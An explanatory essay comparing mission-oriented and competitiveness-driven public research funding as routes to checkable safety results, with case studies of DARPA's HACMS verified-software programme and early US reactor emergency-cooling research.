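# Mission-oriented and competitiveness-driven public funding: which leads to safer AI?

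## Two ways of funding research and what counts as a safety result

Mission-oriented and competitiveness-driven funding are two ways governments pay for research and development. In mission-oriented funding, a government pays to solve a named problem by a stated date or to a stated standard. The usual example is the Apollo programme, in which the United States set out to land a man on the moon and bring him back before the end of the 1960s. In competitiveness-driven funding, a government pays to strengthen its country's firms, market share or technological lead, for instance by subsidising domestic chipmakers to help them catch up with foreign rivals.

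Both kinds of funding now go into artificial intelligence. Either could plausibly lead to AI systems whose safety outsiders can check, but which one does is an open question. A funder with a named problem has to write down what solving it would mean, which gives others something to test. A funder who wants national firms to win markets may care mostly about what a product can do, but those firms also sell to cautious buyers, who ask for standards and proof.

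### Ergas's missions and Mazzucato's

In his 1987 book chapter *Does Technology Policy Matter?*, the economist Henry Ergas compared seven industrial countries by the purpose of their technology policy. He found that the United States, the United Kingdom and France had "mission-oriented" policy, in which the state picked a few large technical goals, mostly tied to national sovereignty, and pursued them through radical innovation. Germany, Switzerland and Sweden had what he called diffusion-oriented policy, which spreads technical ability across industry through vocational training, product standards and cooperative research. Japan did both. In 1981, defence took 54 per cent of government spending on research and development in the United States, 49 per cent in the United Kingdom, 39 per cent in France, 9 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan.

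Ergas saw concentration as the defining feature of mission-oriented funding. A few agencies make the decisions, a few firms, usually large ones, do the work, and most of the money goes to aerospace, electronics and nuclear energy.

Diffusion-oriented policy is related to competitiveness-driven funding but not identical to it. Under diffusion-oriented policy, the German and Swiss governments helped existing firms adapt and left the technical goals to industry. A government that picks one technology and pays national companies to lead in it also wants competitiveness, but it uses the concentrated methods that Ergas associated with missions, as Britain and France did in civilian nuclear energy and telecommunications. The contrast between mission-oriented and competitiveness-driven funding concerns why a government spends, which is separate from how it spends.

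Germany's industrial standards, one of Ergas's diffusion cases, are a reason to avoid a quick verdict about safety. German industry paid for and ran a system of standards that had legal status and specified the performance of components in unusual detail. The motive was commercial, since small engineering firms needed parts that fitted together, but the standards also produced many statements about products that buyers could check. Ergas judged a mission's success by whether it met its product goals, kept to its original time and cost, and achieved its commercial objectives, so safety counts only if it is written into the product goals.

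*Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, Mariana Mazzucato's 2018 report for the European Commission, gave the word "mission" a wider use. It defined missions as "big science deployed to meet big problems", a phrase she credited to Ergas, who had credited it to a 1967 work by Weinberg. But she applied the word to problems such as carbon emissions and plastic in the oceans, which are social as much as technical and which no single agency can solve by giving orders. Her article *Mission-oriented innovation policies*, from the same year, adapted a comparison that Soete and Arundel had drawn in 1993. In the old missions (defence, nuclear power, aerospace), a small group of experts set the goals, and sponsors neglected or actively discouraged the spread of results. In the new ones, many parties shape the direction, and spreading the results is a central aim. The difference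 in how results are spread is probably the most important one for anyone who wants to check a safety claim, because an outsider cannot test what a sponsor keeps inside the programme.

Mazzucato proposed five criteria for choosing missions, and one bears directly on verification. A mission needs a time limit and a target that is either binary (did the crew land and return?) or quantified (have manufacturing emissions fallen by a set percentage from a baseline?). The other criteria are public relevance, realistic ambition, work across disciplines and sectors, and openness to several solutions. She also allowed that a mission that misses its target might still count as a partial success if it produces useful spillovers, and that managers might redefine a mission along the way. This advice is reasonable for innovation policy but risky for safety, because a reactor that exceeds its temperature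 limit is unsafe even if the programme invented a better pump.

### Where the two kinds overlap

Real funding programmes rarely have a single motive. The United States created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched the year before. DARPA's mission of national security is both a public goal and a race with other countries. The agency describes its purpose as never again facing a strategic technical surprise, and it also wants its breakthroughs to make the United States the leading driver of strategic invention.

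Its civilian offshoot in the Department of Energy, ARPA-E, combines mission and competitiveness goals by law. In its governing statute, *42 U.S.C. § 16538*, Congress listed measurable public goals, including lower energy imports, lower emissions, better efficiency and better management of radioactive waste. It also set the goal that the country keep "a technological lead" in advanced energy technologies. The section, titled *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (2007), appears in the United States Code under the heading "Protecting America's Competitive Edge Through Energy". When the agency received $398 million of economic stimulus money for 2009 and 2010, the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Projects Agency Energy Program Plan* required, as a minimum condition for funding, that each new technology promise lower imports, lower emissions or better efficiency, and also help to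 keep the American lead.

The overlap runs the other way too. Mazzucato argued that missions "can be critical for European competitiveness", and suggested that a quantum computing programme could have a strong social impact if its sponsors framed it around cyber security, industrial processes or health care. Her institute at University College London, IIPP, now advises governments on "mission-oriented industrial strategies", a label that combines the two kinds of funding. In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, Robert Atkinson, who founded a Washington think tank on technology policy, calls the whole approach a fad that has governments inventing missions to justify intervention. His criticism is too sweeping for Apollo or a well-specified emissions target, but it fits the quantum example, where reframing turns a technology programme into a mission while the research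 could stay the same.

A programme's label is therefore a weak guide to how it funds research. The funder's published call for applications is a better one, especially what it requires applicants to promise and what failure would make the funder stop paying. A battery team can miss a cost target, for example, but it is hard to see how it could miss "a technological lead". By this test, the early ARPA-E was mainly a mission funder with a competitive justification.

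### What makes a safety property verifiable

A verifiable safety property is a statement about a system's behavior that someone other than its builder can check by proof, measurement or attack. "This system is trustworthy" does not qualify, because no observation would show whether it is true.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. For example, it can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. If the operating system gives the program *n* addresses starting at *b*, the proof shows that every write lands from *b* to *b + n − 1*, for every possible input and at every step. A million test runs would cover only a tiny part of a practically endless number of cases. A sceptic can rerun the proof checker without trusting the programmer. DARPA's HACMS programme funded proofs about vehicle software. Such a proof holds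 only for the processor and compiler that its writers assumed, so a faulty chip can still write anywhere.

The claim that a reactor's fuel will stay below a temperature limit is about physics, so a proof checker alone cannot settle it. If a large coolant pipe breaks, the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and engineers have to show that its hottest point stays below the temperature at which the metal casing around it would begin to fail. They calculate the temperature at that point with a model of heat and water flow, use pessimistic values for the uncertain quantities, and compare the model with experiments on heated rigs. An outsider can repeat the calculation with harsher assumptions, or run experiments on a rig that the reactor's builder did not design.

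The property is statistical for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories (road signs, for instance). Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *ε* for the largest alteration under consideration. The error rate under altered inputs is the share of images for which some alteration *δ* no larger than *ε* produces a wrong answer:

Pr[ there is a *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* ] ≤ *α*

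The property is that this share stays under the bound *α*. Attacks give a lower bound on the error, because every image that an attacker manages to flip counts towards it. A certification method proves, for one image at a time, that no alteration within *ε* changes the answer, and the share of images it cannot certify gives an upper bound. If a method certifies the correct answer on 92 per cent of 10,000 random test images, the error on those images is at most 8 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then puts the error on all images from the same source below 9.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. These bounds do not cover images from another source, or alterations of a kind that *ε* does not measure.

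All three claims depend on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the parts that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes for AI systems. The world model is the assumed chip and compiler for the memory claim, the physics of heat and water for the reactor, and the source of the images together with the permitted alterations for the classifier. A guarantee can fail because the verifier made a mistake, the specification left out something that mattered, or the world differed from the model. The model has to cover every effect that bears on the specification, preferably with a pessimistic margin, but it can leave out the rest. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a guarantee may also be a probability, and it may cover only some modules of a system. Partial guarantees are useful but easy to overstate, since an aircraft's software may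 keep to its own memory and still cause a crash.

Safety is also distinct from security, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines as protection from deliberate attack, while safety is protection from unintentional harm. Usage varies, however. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which collects definitions, the one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concerns unintended behaviour in machine learning systems, while Wikipedia's includes misuse. A single property can serve both purposes. Preventing stray writes to memory, for example, protects against both programmers' mistakes and intruders. Testing for accidents can involve estimating how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. But an attacker looks for any input that causes a failure, so the average failure rate is of little use to the defender, and the tester has to look for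 the worst case. A defence funder who pays for security also gets safety only to the extent that the same property prevents accidents.

Capability research, which aims to make systems able to do more, can overlap with safety research because a more accurate classifier also makes fewer dangerous mistakes. It produces a safety result when someone states a bound on the system's behavior and an outsider can check whether the system stays within it.

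### The ARPA model

The most imitated form of mission funding is named after ARPA, DARPA's original name. In this model, a programme manager designs a programme, picks the teams and can redirect the work. Managers typically stay for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and the agency says the short term creates urgency. At ARPA-E, Congress limited terms to three years, with renewal allowed, and let the director hire up to 120 specialists outside the civil service laws.

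The manager consults outside experts, sets the goals and publishes a call with numerical targets. For batteries the target might be a price per unit of stored energy; for the classifier above it would be a pair of values for *ε* and *α*. Several teams then pursue the target by different routes. Ergas thought this experimentation was an American advantage that came from scale, since France usually lacked the resources to back more than one design. ARPA-E's managers choose projects on merit, weighing novelty, the applicants' record and commercial prospects. Applicants must show that they have tried to raise private money or that the project could not survive commercially on its own.

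Mission-oriented funders pay in instalments, each of which depends on reaching the previous milestone, a result due by a set date. Mazzucato recommended this practice, called "stage-gate", to the European Commission. Teams that fall behind can lose their funding, and the law requires ARPA-E's director to end programmes that are not achieving their goals. However, Ergas found British officials reluctant to write penalty clauses or stop failing projects, particularly when stopping would endanger a domestic supplier. Their wish to protect national industry weakened enforcement of the mission's goals. Ergas also observed that the US Congress closed some largely civilian programmes too early. He suggested, citing Brooks (1983), that this may have left private companies to pay too much of the bill for nuclear safety and decommissioning.

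The last step is adoption, when a buyer, firm or regulator uses a result after the grant ends. DARPA focuses on proof of concept and relies on "transition partners" to put the technology into use. Congress told ARPA-E to look for federal purchasing programmes that could demonstrate its technologies, and reserved at least 5 per cent of the agency's appropriation for technology transfer and outreach.

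For safety, the weak point in this design is that *42 U.S.C. § 16538* doesn't require anyone outside the agency to test a project's result. Under the statute, the same official sets a programme's goals, selects the projects and monitors their progress. Congress did authorise the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate ARPA-E as a whole. It also made information about award winners' commercial plans, outside investment and licensing revenue confidential, which makes adoption hard to trace.

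### Four questions, and the limits of chosen cases

Reactor tests, computing consortia and AI grants have little in common on the surface, so comparing them takes the same questions each time.

1. What did the funder ask for? The wording of the call matters more than the speeches around it, above all whether it names a property and a number.
2. Who tested the result? The builder, the funder's own staff, an independent laboratory and a red team (testers paid to break a system) offer very different degrees of assurance.
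3. What happened when the plan slipped? The funder may have stopped the work, extended it, or quietly changed the target.
4. Who used the result? A proof that no buyer, firm or regulator takes up protects nobody.

The answers cannot prove that one kind of funding causes safer technology. Well-documented programmes tend to be famous successes or failures, so ordinary ones are underrepresented. Publicity also varies by country. Ergas found that American defence programmes generally released their results or at least circulated them widely, while British and French ones kept them within a small circle, so equally good safety results could be easier to find in one country than in another. Funders also choose which problems to work on. If governments set missions mostly in fields where engineers already know how to write a specification, such as aerospace, missions will seem to produce checkable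 results regardless of what the funding contributes.

Ergas's central hypothesis was that technology policy is "a facilitating rather than explanatory factor", and he wrote in the abstract of *Does Technology Policy Matter?* that its effect depends "overwhelmingly" on the environment. For example, a regulator's power to refuse a licence might explain a safety result better than the grant that paid for the experiment. To separate the effects of funding and regulation, a researcher would need to compare similar projects that received different kinds of funding more or less by chance. Studies of ARPA-E and US Air Force awards come closest to this.

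Hand-picked cases can still refute a general claim. For example, a single competitiveness programme that produced an independently tested safety property would disprove the claim that such programmes never do. Cases can also show how events unfolded, such as whether a test was run because the funding call required it or because an accident had alarmed the funder.

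## HACMS: DARPA's programme for provably secure vehicle software

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid researchers to build vehicle software that hackers could not take over, and paid a red team to attack it. The programme responded to a demonstrated threat. In 2011 the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage had replaced the software of an ordinary car without touching it, in one case through a doctored song file played on the CD player. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed the programme, recount this attack in *The HACMS program* (2017). Theirs is a funder's account, though more guarded than DARPA's publicity.

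### What DARPA asked for

At a briefing for applicants in February 2012, DARPA stated the goal as a theorem. In its slides, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), it required researchers to prove that a finished program does what its functional specification requires, obeys its safety and security policies and stays within its resource limits. The proof had to hold whenever the program ran on hardware, and in surroundings, that matched a written description. DARPA wanted no exceptions under those conditions and set no figure such as an acceptable number of faults per thousand lines.

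The slides also defined a successful attack as one in which the red team injected its own code, made sensors report false values or kept users from completing a mission. The red team would test the original vehicles in the first six months and the rebuilt ones at the end of each of three 18-month phases. DARPA told applicants that the teams would not compete and that it did not expect to drop any of them. This removed the threat of cancellation that milestone funding usually relies on, so the red team's tests were probably the main source of pressure.

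Each team worked on two vehicles, an open research platform that every researcher could study and a restricted military vehicle. The "Air Team" used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA discouraged the use of vehicles classified above Secret, and the researchers who built the proof tools needed no security clearance. As a result, the Air Team could publish its models, tools and quadcopter code, so outsiders can check HACMS far more easily than the closed defence programmes that Ergas described in Britain and France.

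DARPA also started HACMS when the field was ready. Fisher and colleagues write that two existing results were crucial to the decision to fund it: seL4, an operating-system kernel that an Australian team had proved correct, and CompCert, a verified compiler from the French institute INRIA. Because researchers had already verified software of useful size, DARPA paid to find out whether verified parts could protect a real vehicle. The programme is therefore good evidence of what a mission can do in a field that is ready for it, but weaker evidence that missions make fields ready.

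### How the proofs work

Formal verification starts from a written specification, a mathematical description of everything a program may do. Take the scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which task runs next. In slightly simplified form, seL4's specification of it takes only a few lines: choose any task that is ready and switch to it, or switch to the idle task. The C code that does this efficiently runs to hundreds of lines. Write *A* for the specification and *C* for the code. The code *refines* the specification if

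behaviours(*C*) ⊆ behaviours(*A*).

The code may do less than the specification allows, for instance by always choosing the most urgent task, but it may never do anything the specification doesn't allow.

Nobody can list all the behaviours of a kernel, so the researchers reason about one step of the code at a time. They define when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. They then show that, from any two matching states, whatever step the code takes, the specification permits a step that leads to matching states again. If the two match at the start, they match after every later step. The researchers can then prove a rule such as "no program changes data without permission" about the short specification, and it also holds for the code.

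People write such proofs with a proof assistant, which for seL4 is Isabelle/HOL. A small core inside it accepts a step only if the step follows from the rules of logic, so the software that searches for proofs can be large and have bugs without letting a false theorem through. A sceptic has to trust the core and read the specification, but can skip the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof.

A microkernel such as seL4 is the part of an operating system that has to run with full control of the hardware. A program running on seL4 can use an object, such as a stretch of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a *capability*, a token that names the object and lists the permitted operations. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports the kernel developers' proof that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives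 it, or read or alter another's data without permission. For one family of ARM processors, the developers extended the proof to the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The HACMS engineers used this isolation to divide up a vehicle's mission computer. They put the camera and Wi-Fi software, which they assumed an attacker could break, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running ordinary Linux. A separate component held the encryption keys and was the only route to the flight computer. An intruder who controlled the camera could send messages to that component, but it would forward only authenticated commands.

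Those messages pass through a parser, a routine that turns outside input into data in memory. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers and describes how the programme verified its own. The Air Team proved that its quadcopter drops every malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually acts on every proper command that reaches it. With only the first proof, a drone that ignored every message would have counted as secure.

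### The attacks

The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles and had little trouble. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone itself. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, a paper by members of the Air Team, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that the red team compromised the Little Bird within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

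The Air Team then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. DARPA's case study accurately describes these lines as written "with formal methods", but that phrase covers guarantees of very different strength. The full correctness proof covered the kernel, while the team wrote the flight-control software in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors by design. Klein and colleagues point out that Ivory code will not crash or overrun its memory, but that without further proof nobody knows whether it computes the right thing.

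After 16 months the red team received the rebuilt quadcopter, with all its source code and design documents, and failed to break into it in six weeks. DARPA held this security test even though the quadcopter had only about 80 per cent of the original's ability to follow satellite waypoints.

In the next phase, DARPA repeated the process with the helicopter. The red team again had six weeks and again found no way in from outside. DARPA then gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the partition that ran the camera software. They could destroy the camera application, but they could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. The Little Bird's flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule.

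The last attacks took place in flight, near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017. The attackers used malicious camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. They also tried to spread a virus through the mission computer from a doctored maintenance device plugged into the USB port. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers got into some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

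DARPA's account is more dramatic than the researchers'. Its case study says the agency was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots, who were at the controls. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, required by the aviation regulator, who did not touch the controls. The two accounts may describe different flights. According to DARPA, the red team failed and nobody has hacked the system since. The case study does not mention the compromised subsystems, though they do not contradict this claim, because the design assumed that attackers would take over the camera. DARPA also writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Klein and colleagues had proved the kernel's isolation, but they say that their argument for the security of the whole aircraft remained informal.

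The red team's final verdict, which Cofer and colleagues quote, falls between the two. The team judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rare even in hardened systems already in service. In the verified components it assessed in the last phase, it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures.

This testing was not fully independent, because DARPA hired both the attackers and the builders. Fisher, the programme's first manager, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team attended design meetings. Cofer and colleagues call its members "friendly adversaries" and say the team's findings went into the next version. This is a good way to find flaws, and it gave the attackers more knowledge than a real enemy would have. It is less suited to judging how secure the software was, since the testers had helped to improve it.

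On 6 August 2021, DARPA let visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, try to take over the quadcopter. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that nobody succeeded. Visitors could crash the camera software, but the link to the ground station kept working. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, as safety rules required. The exhibit was a weaker test than the six weeks of professional work, but it was the only one open to people DARPA had not chosen.

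### What the proofs cost

seL4's developers wrote about 480,000 lines of proof for roughly 10,000 lines of code. Klein and colleagues put the proof labour at 18 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. Design and coding took another two person-years. A comparable microkernel without proof took six person-years, so verification multiplied the labour by about 3.3. These figures exclude nine person-years that the team spent on better proof tools.

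At the same rate, verifying the quadcopter's 100,000 lines would have taken more than 200 person-years. The HACMS teams avoided this by verifying a small amount of code and reusing it often. Once the kernel's proof existed, a new system that fitted the design needed person-weeks of proof work, according to Klein and colleagues. They also estimated that certifying the same amount of code in the traditional way, to the highest grade of the international Common Criteria scheme for secure products, would take 45.9 person-years, or 2.3 times as much as seL4 took. That comparison comes from the kernel's own developers and relies on a cost model, since nobody put seL4 through the certification.

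The Air Team's project, SMACCM, cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group behind seL4. It funded five partners: Trustworthy Systems, Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota. The total excludes the separate team working on ground robots and army trucks, and the original proof of seL4, which HACMS inherited. Four million dollars a year is modest for a rebuilt drone and a hardened helicopter, but a funder starting without a verified kernel would have paid much more.

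The loss of speed was a smaller drawback. A basic message between two programs takes 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on a related unverified kernel. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specification and assumptions that people wrote down, and people get both wrong. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert, a partly verified compiler. Those few were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time turned up no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, where every other compiler they tested had bugs.

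HACMS's guarantees had several limits. Its threat model assumed correct hardware and attackers without physical access, although later tests relaxed the second assumption by allowing a doctored maintenance device. The model excluded radio jamming because nobody can prevent it. The kernel's proofs do not cover timing channels, through which a program infers secrets from how long operations take. Boeing kept an unverified commercial operating system on the Little Bird's flight computer because the hardware required it. The engineers accepted this because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. They also left most of the tool that assembled the final software unverified.

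Cofer and colleagues built a judgement about safety into the specification by assuming that an authorised user may give a military drone any command, including one that destroys it. A vehicle that flies into a hillside on a valid order therefore meets its requirements, and so does one that obeys a thief with stolen credentials. The proofs concern who controls the vehicle and give very little assurance that this person will fly it well.

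Most of what HACMS established is therefore security in the sense of the previous section, but some of it was safety as well. The Little Bird received a verified geofence monitor, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and verified software that determines whether the aircraft is on the ground. The geofence works whether an attacker or a programmer's mistake causes the fault. Klein and colleagues write that the method suits properties that the structure of a system can enforce, and that it is less useful when a property depends on the behaviour of many large components.

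### PROVERS and the slow uptake

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would require proofs of correctness, that contractors would learn to supply them, and that the same firms would then use the skill in insulin pumps and pacemakers. During the last phase, researchers worked with military programmes on ground robots, driverless transport vehicles, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report, and some also produced a working demonstration. Congress responded with a clause in a defence authorisation act that directed the Department of Defense to study tools such as those from HACMS, but did not require it to buy them. In April 2025, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* still described broad adoption as "needed".

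One obstacle is that engineers have to revise a proof whenever they change the code or its specification. Defense and Munitions noted this when it reported a $6 million award to BAE Systems under PROVERS, a successor programme. When DARPA (2023) announced PROVERS, it promised tools that software engineers could use without training in formal methods, and less work repairing proofs. The PROVERS teams have since added AI agents that draft models, code and proofs.

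In September 2025 a PROVERS team led by Collins Aerospace, successor to Rockwell Collins, reported its first integration of seL4 with a commercial product, RapidEdge, which lets several drones carry out a mission together. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a simulated surveillance mission in which RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. Only the mission computer was real hardware. Two of the RapidEdge applications ran outside seL4 because the kernel's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished.

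Cofer lists a smaller attack surface and strong isolation among the benefits. Klein and colleagues had described the same step, putting a whole existing system into one virtual machine, as the start of a retrofit, and said that it adds no security by itself. Security improves when engineers split the system into parts, because until then an intruder who gets into the virtual machine can reach everything in it. The 2025 result is therefore a less advanced design than the one Boeing flew in 2017. It is valuable because a contractor has started to apply the method to a product it sells.

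Use of seL4 elsewhere has grown, mostly among governments and firms with unusually high stakes. At the seL4 Summit (2026), the kernel's annual conference, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on ten years of work with seL4, and a contractor described satellite software that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on it. The engineering company ABB was evaluating the kernel for power and transport equipment. ARIA, a British research funder, has partly modelled its Safeguarded AI programme on HACMS.

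Ordinary companies had clear reasons to hold back from formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in the field worldwide. They add that proofs delay a product's release, which matters greatly in most markets, and that society has not usually held software makers responsible for flaws in their code. A firm that skips the proof saves money, and its customers bear most of the loss from any flaws. Companies do adopt formal methods when they are quick and the property is narrow. Facebook's tool INFER checks a code change in under ten minutes, but it proves only the absence of two common kinds of error.

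DARPA officials have been more hopeful. Richards told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2021 that formal methods had reached a "tipping point" and that companies were applying them at scale. The magazine gave as examples verified components in web browsers and at Amazon's cloud business. DARPA repeated Richards's phrase when it launched PROVERS two years later. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, however, blamed the field itself at the 2026 summit, arguing that formal methods had suffered from painful tools, over-promising and too little use outside the laboratory.

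A panel at the same summit described a deadlock in which firms will not invest in the technology without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require proofs, and the authorities are waiting for the technology to mature. DARPA's funding could address only the last of these problems. Regulation may now ease the others. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products, and standards bodies are writing technical rules that firms can follow to comply. The draft standard for operating systems originally did not mention formal verification, so a company with a proof would still have had to produce weaker evidence as well. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation proposed three additions that recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafters have accepted all three. If the additions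 remain in the final standard, a company selling an operating system in Europe will be able to use its proof to comply with the law.

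## US nuclear reactor safety research, 1954 to 1988

No authority yet requires verified software, but the US has licensed private nuclear reactors since 1954, when Congress allowed companies to own them on condition that they held a federal licence. For the next twenty years, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both issued the licences and was responsible for getting reactors built. It also decided how much to spend on reactor safety research.

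Congress gave the AEC three jobs in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954: developing weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the act mostly to the Cold War. Few officials thought the country needed nuclear electricity soon, but many feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first, and one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The AEC's programme was therefore a mission with a competitive motive, like DARPA's, and safety was a condition that reactors had to meet rather than the goal.

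The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC approved a breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach in Michigan, although its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had grave reservations about building one so early. In October 1966 two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), two pieces of metal that engineers had added to limit the damage from an accident had come loose and blocked the coolant. Walker wrote this history for the AEC's successor, with full access to the records and, he says, no restrictions on his conclusions.

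### Loss of coolant and the temperature of the cladding

Most American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the core. The fuel sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and this water escapes. Engineers treated a complete break in the largest pipe feeding the core as the worst case. Because the water is under high pressure, much of it turns to steam and rushes out, a phase called the blowdown. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the emergency core cooling system has to get fresh water to it before the cladding overheats.

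Hot zirconium reacts with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the metal brittle. If the tubes shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through, and it may melt even though the emergency system is working.

The property to measure is therefore the peak temperature of the cladding. Since 1973 the federal limit has been 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204 °C). If *T*(*x*, *t*) is the calculated temperature at point *x* on the cladding and time *t* in the accident, a plant's owner has to show that

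max *T*(*x*, *t*) ≤ 2,200 °F,

and also meet limits on how much of the metal reacts. The rule applies to a calculated temperature because nobody is going to break the main pipe of a working power station. It therefore protects people only if the real temperature would be no higher than the calculated one, and engineers need experiments to find that out.

Until the mid-1960s the AEC worried less about emergency cooling, because it expected the containment building around a reactor to hold in radioactivity even if the core melted. Utilities then began ordering much larger plants. In October 1967 an AEC task force reported that a molten core might break through the containment of such a plant, which left emergency cooling as the main protection. The AEC announced the report in a press release that left out the findings. It also withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to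 get.

### The breeder and the light-water budget

The AEC was already preparing an experiment that could test emergency cooling, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). Researchers would deliberately break a pipe in a 50-megawatt (thermal) reactor at the AEC's testing station in Idaho. In 1967 the AEC changed the experiment's main aim from observing an accident run its course to testing whether emergency cooling could stop one. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned to start nuclear tests in May 1971. By early 1970 the AEC expected the culminating tests no earlier than late 1974.

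Walker gives several reasons for LOFT's delay. Phillips managed the project badly, and the change of aim nearly halted construction for two years. The AEC also insisted on the quality standards of a commercial plant, although Phillips objected that LOFT was meant to have an accident. Money was also short. Federal budget officials, looking for savings to pay for the Vietnam War and social programmes, asked why safety research should grow when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

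Milton Shaw, the official who divided the money, ran both breeder development and light-water safety research. His superiors wanted the breeder quickly, and Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called it "a priority national goal". Spending on light-water research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Over the same period the AEC gave a growing share to breeder safety, $5.2 million in the 1969 fiscal year and $7 million in 1970, which was close to the amount light-water research had lost. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of LOFT's delay, but they clearly affected smaller projects, some of which stopped. The AEC's regulatory staff needed the results to judge licence applications but had no control over the budget.

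Reactor manufacturers did not make up the difference. They paid for some tests, but they considered their designs safe already and saw little use in studying unlikely accidents. An observer at one meeting noted their view that the AEC should pay to answer the questions it had raised. General Electric and Westinghouse competed fiercely in these years, and both sold plants at a heavy loss to win orders, so neither had much reason to fund research that might raise doubts about its own product.

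### The Semiscale tests

While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho ran smaller experiments in an apparatus called Semiscale. Its electrically heated core was nine inches (23 cm) long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and it had one loop of coolant piping, while commercial plants had two to four. The researchers heated the core, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. In four tests in November and December 1970, about 90 per cent of that coolant flowed out of the break without reaching the core.

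Olson (1972), in *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report*, worked out the cause from three tests, one without emergency coolant for comparison. For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of the new water out of the break. As the steam slowed, water collected at the bottom of the vessel until it blocked the steam's way out. Pressure then built up and released in bursts, which eventually drove out nearly all the water. At most about 75 pounds (34 kg) collected, too little to reach the bottom of the core. The cladding was about as hot with emergency cooling as without it.

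Olson also warned that nobody could apply these results directly to a full-sized reactor. Walker agrees that the single loop made it easier for water to miss the core. But the Semiscale tests showed that the computer models had failed to predict the behaviour of a simple apparatus, and the safety case for every licensed plant rested on such models. A scientist who worked on the tests thought a real core would probably flood, but could not say how large the margin of safety was.

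At about the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory found problems with the cladding itself. Manufacturers said it would survive up to 2,700 °F, but in Oak Ridge's tests it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F. The tubes could also swell by more than 100 per cent, narrowing the channels for water, whereas industry had found a maximum of 60 per cent.

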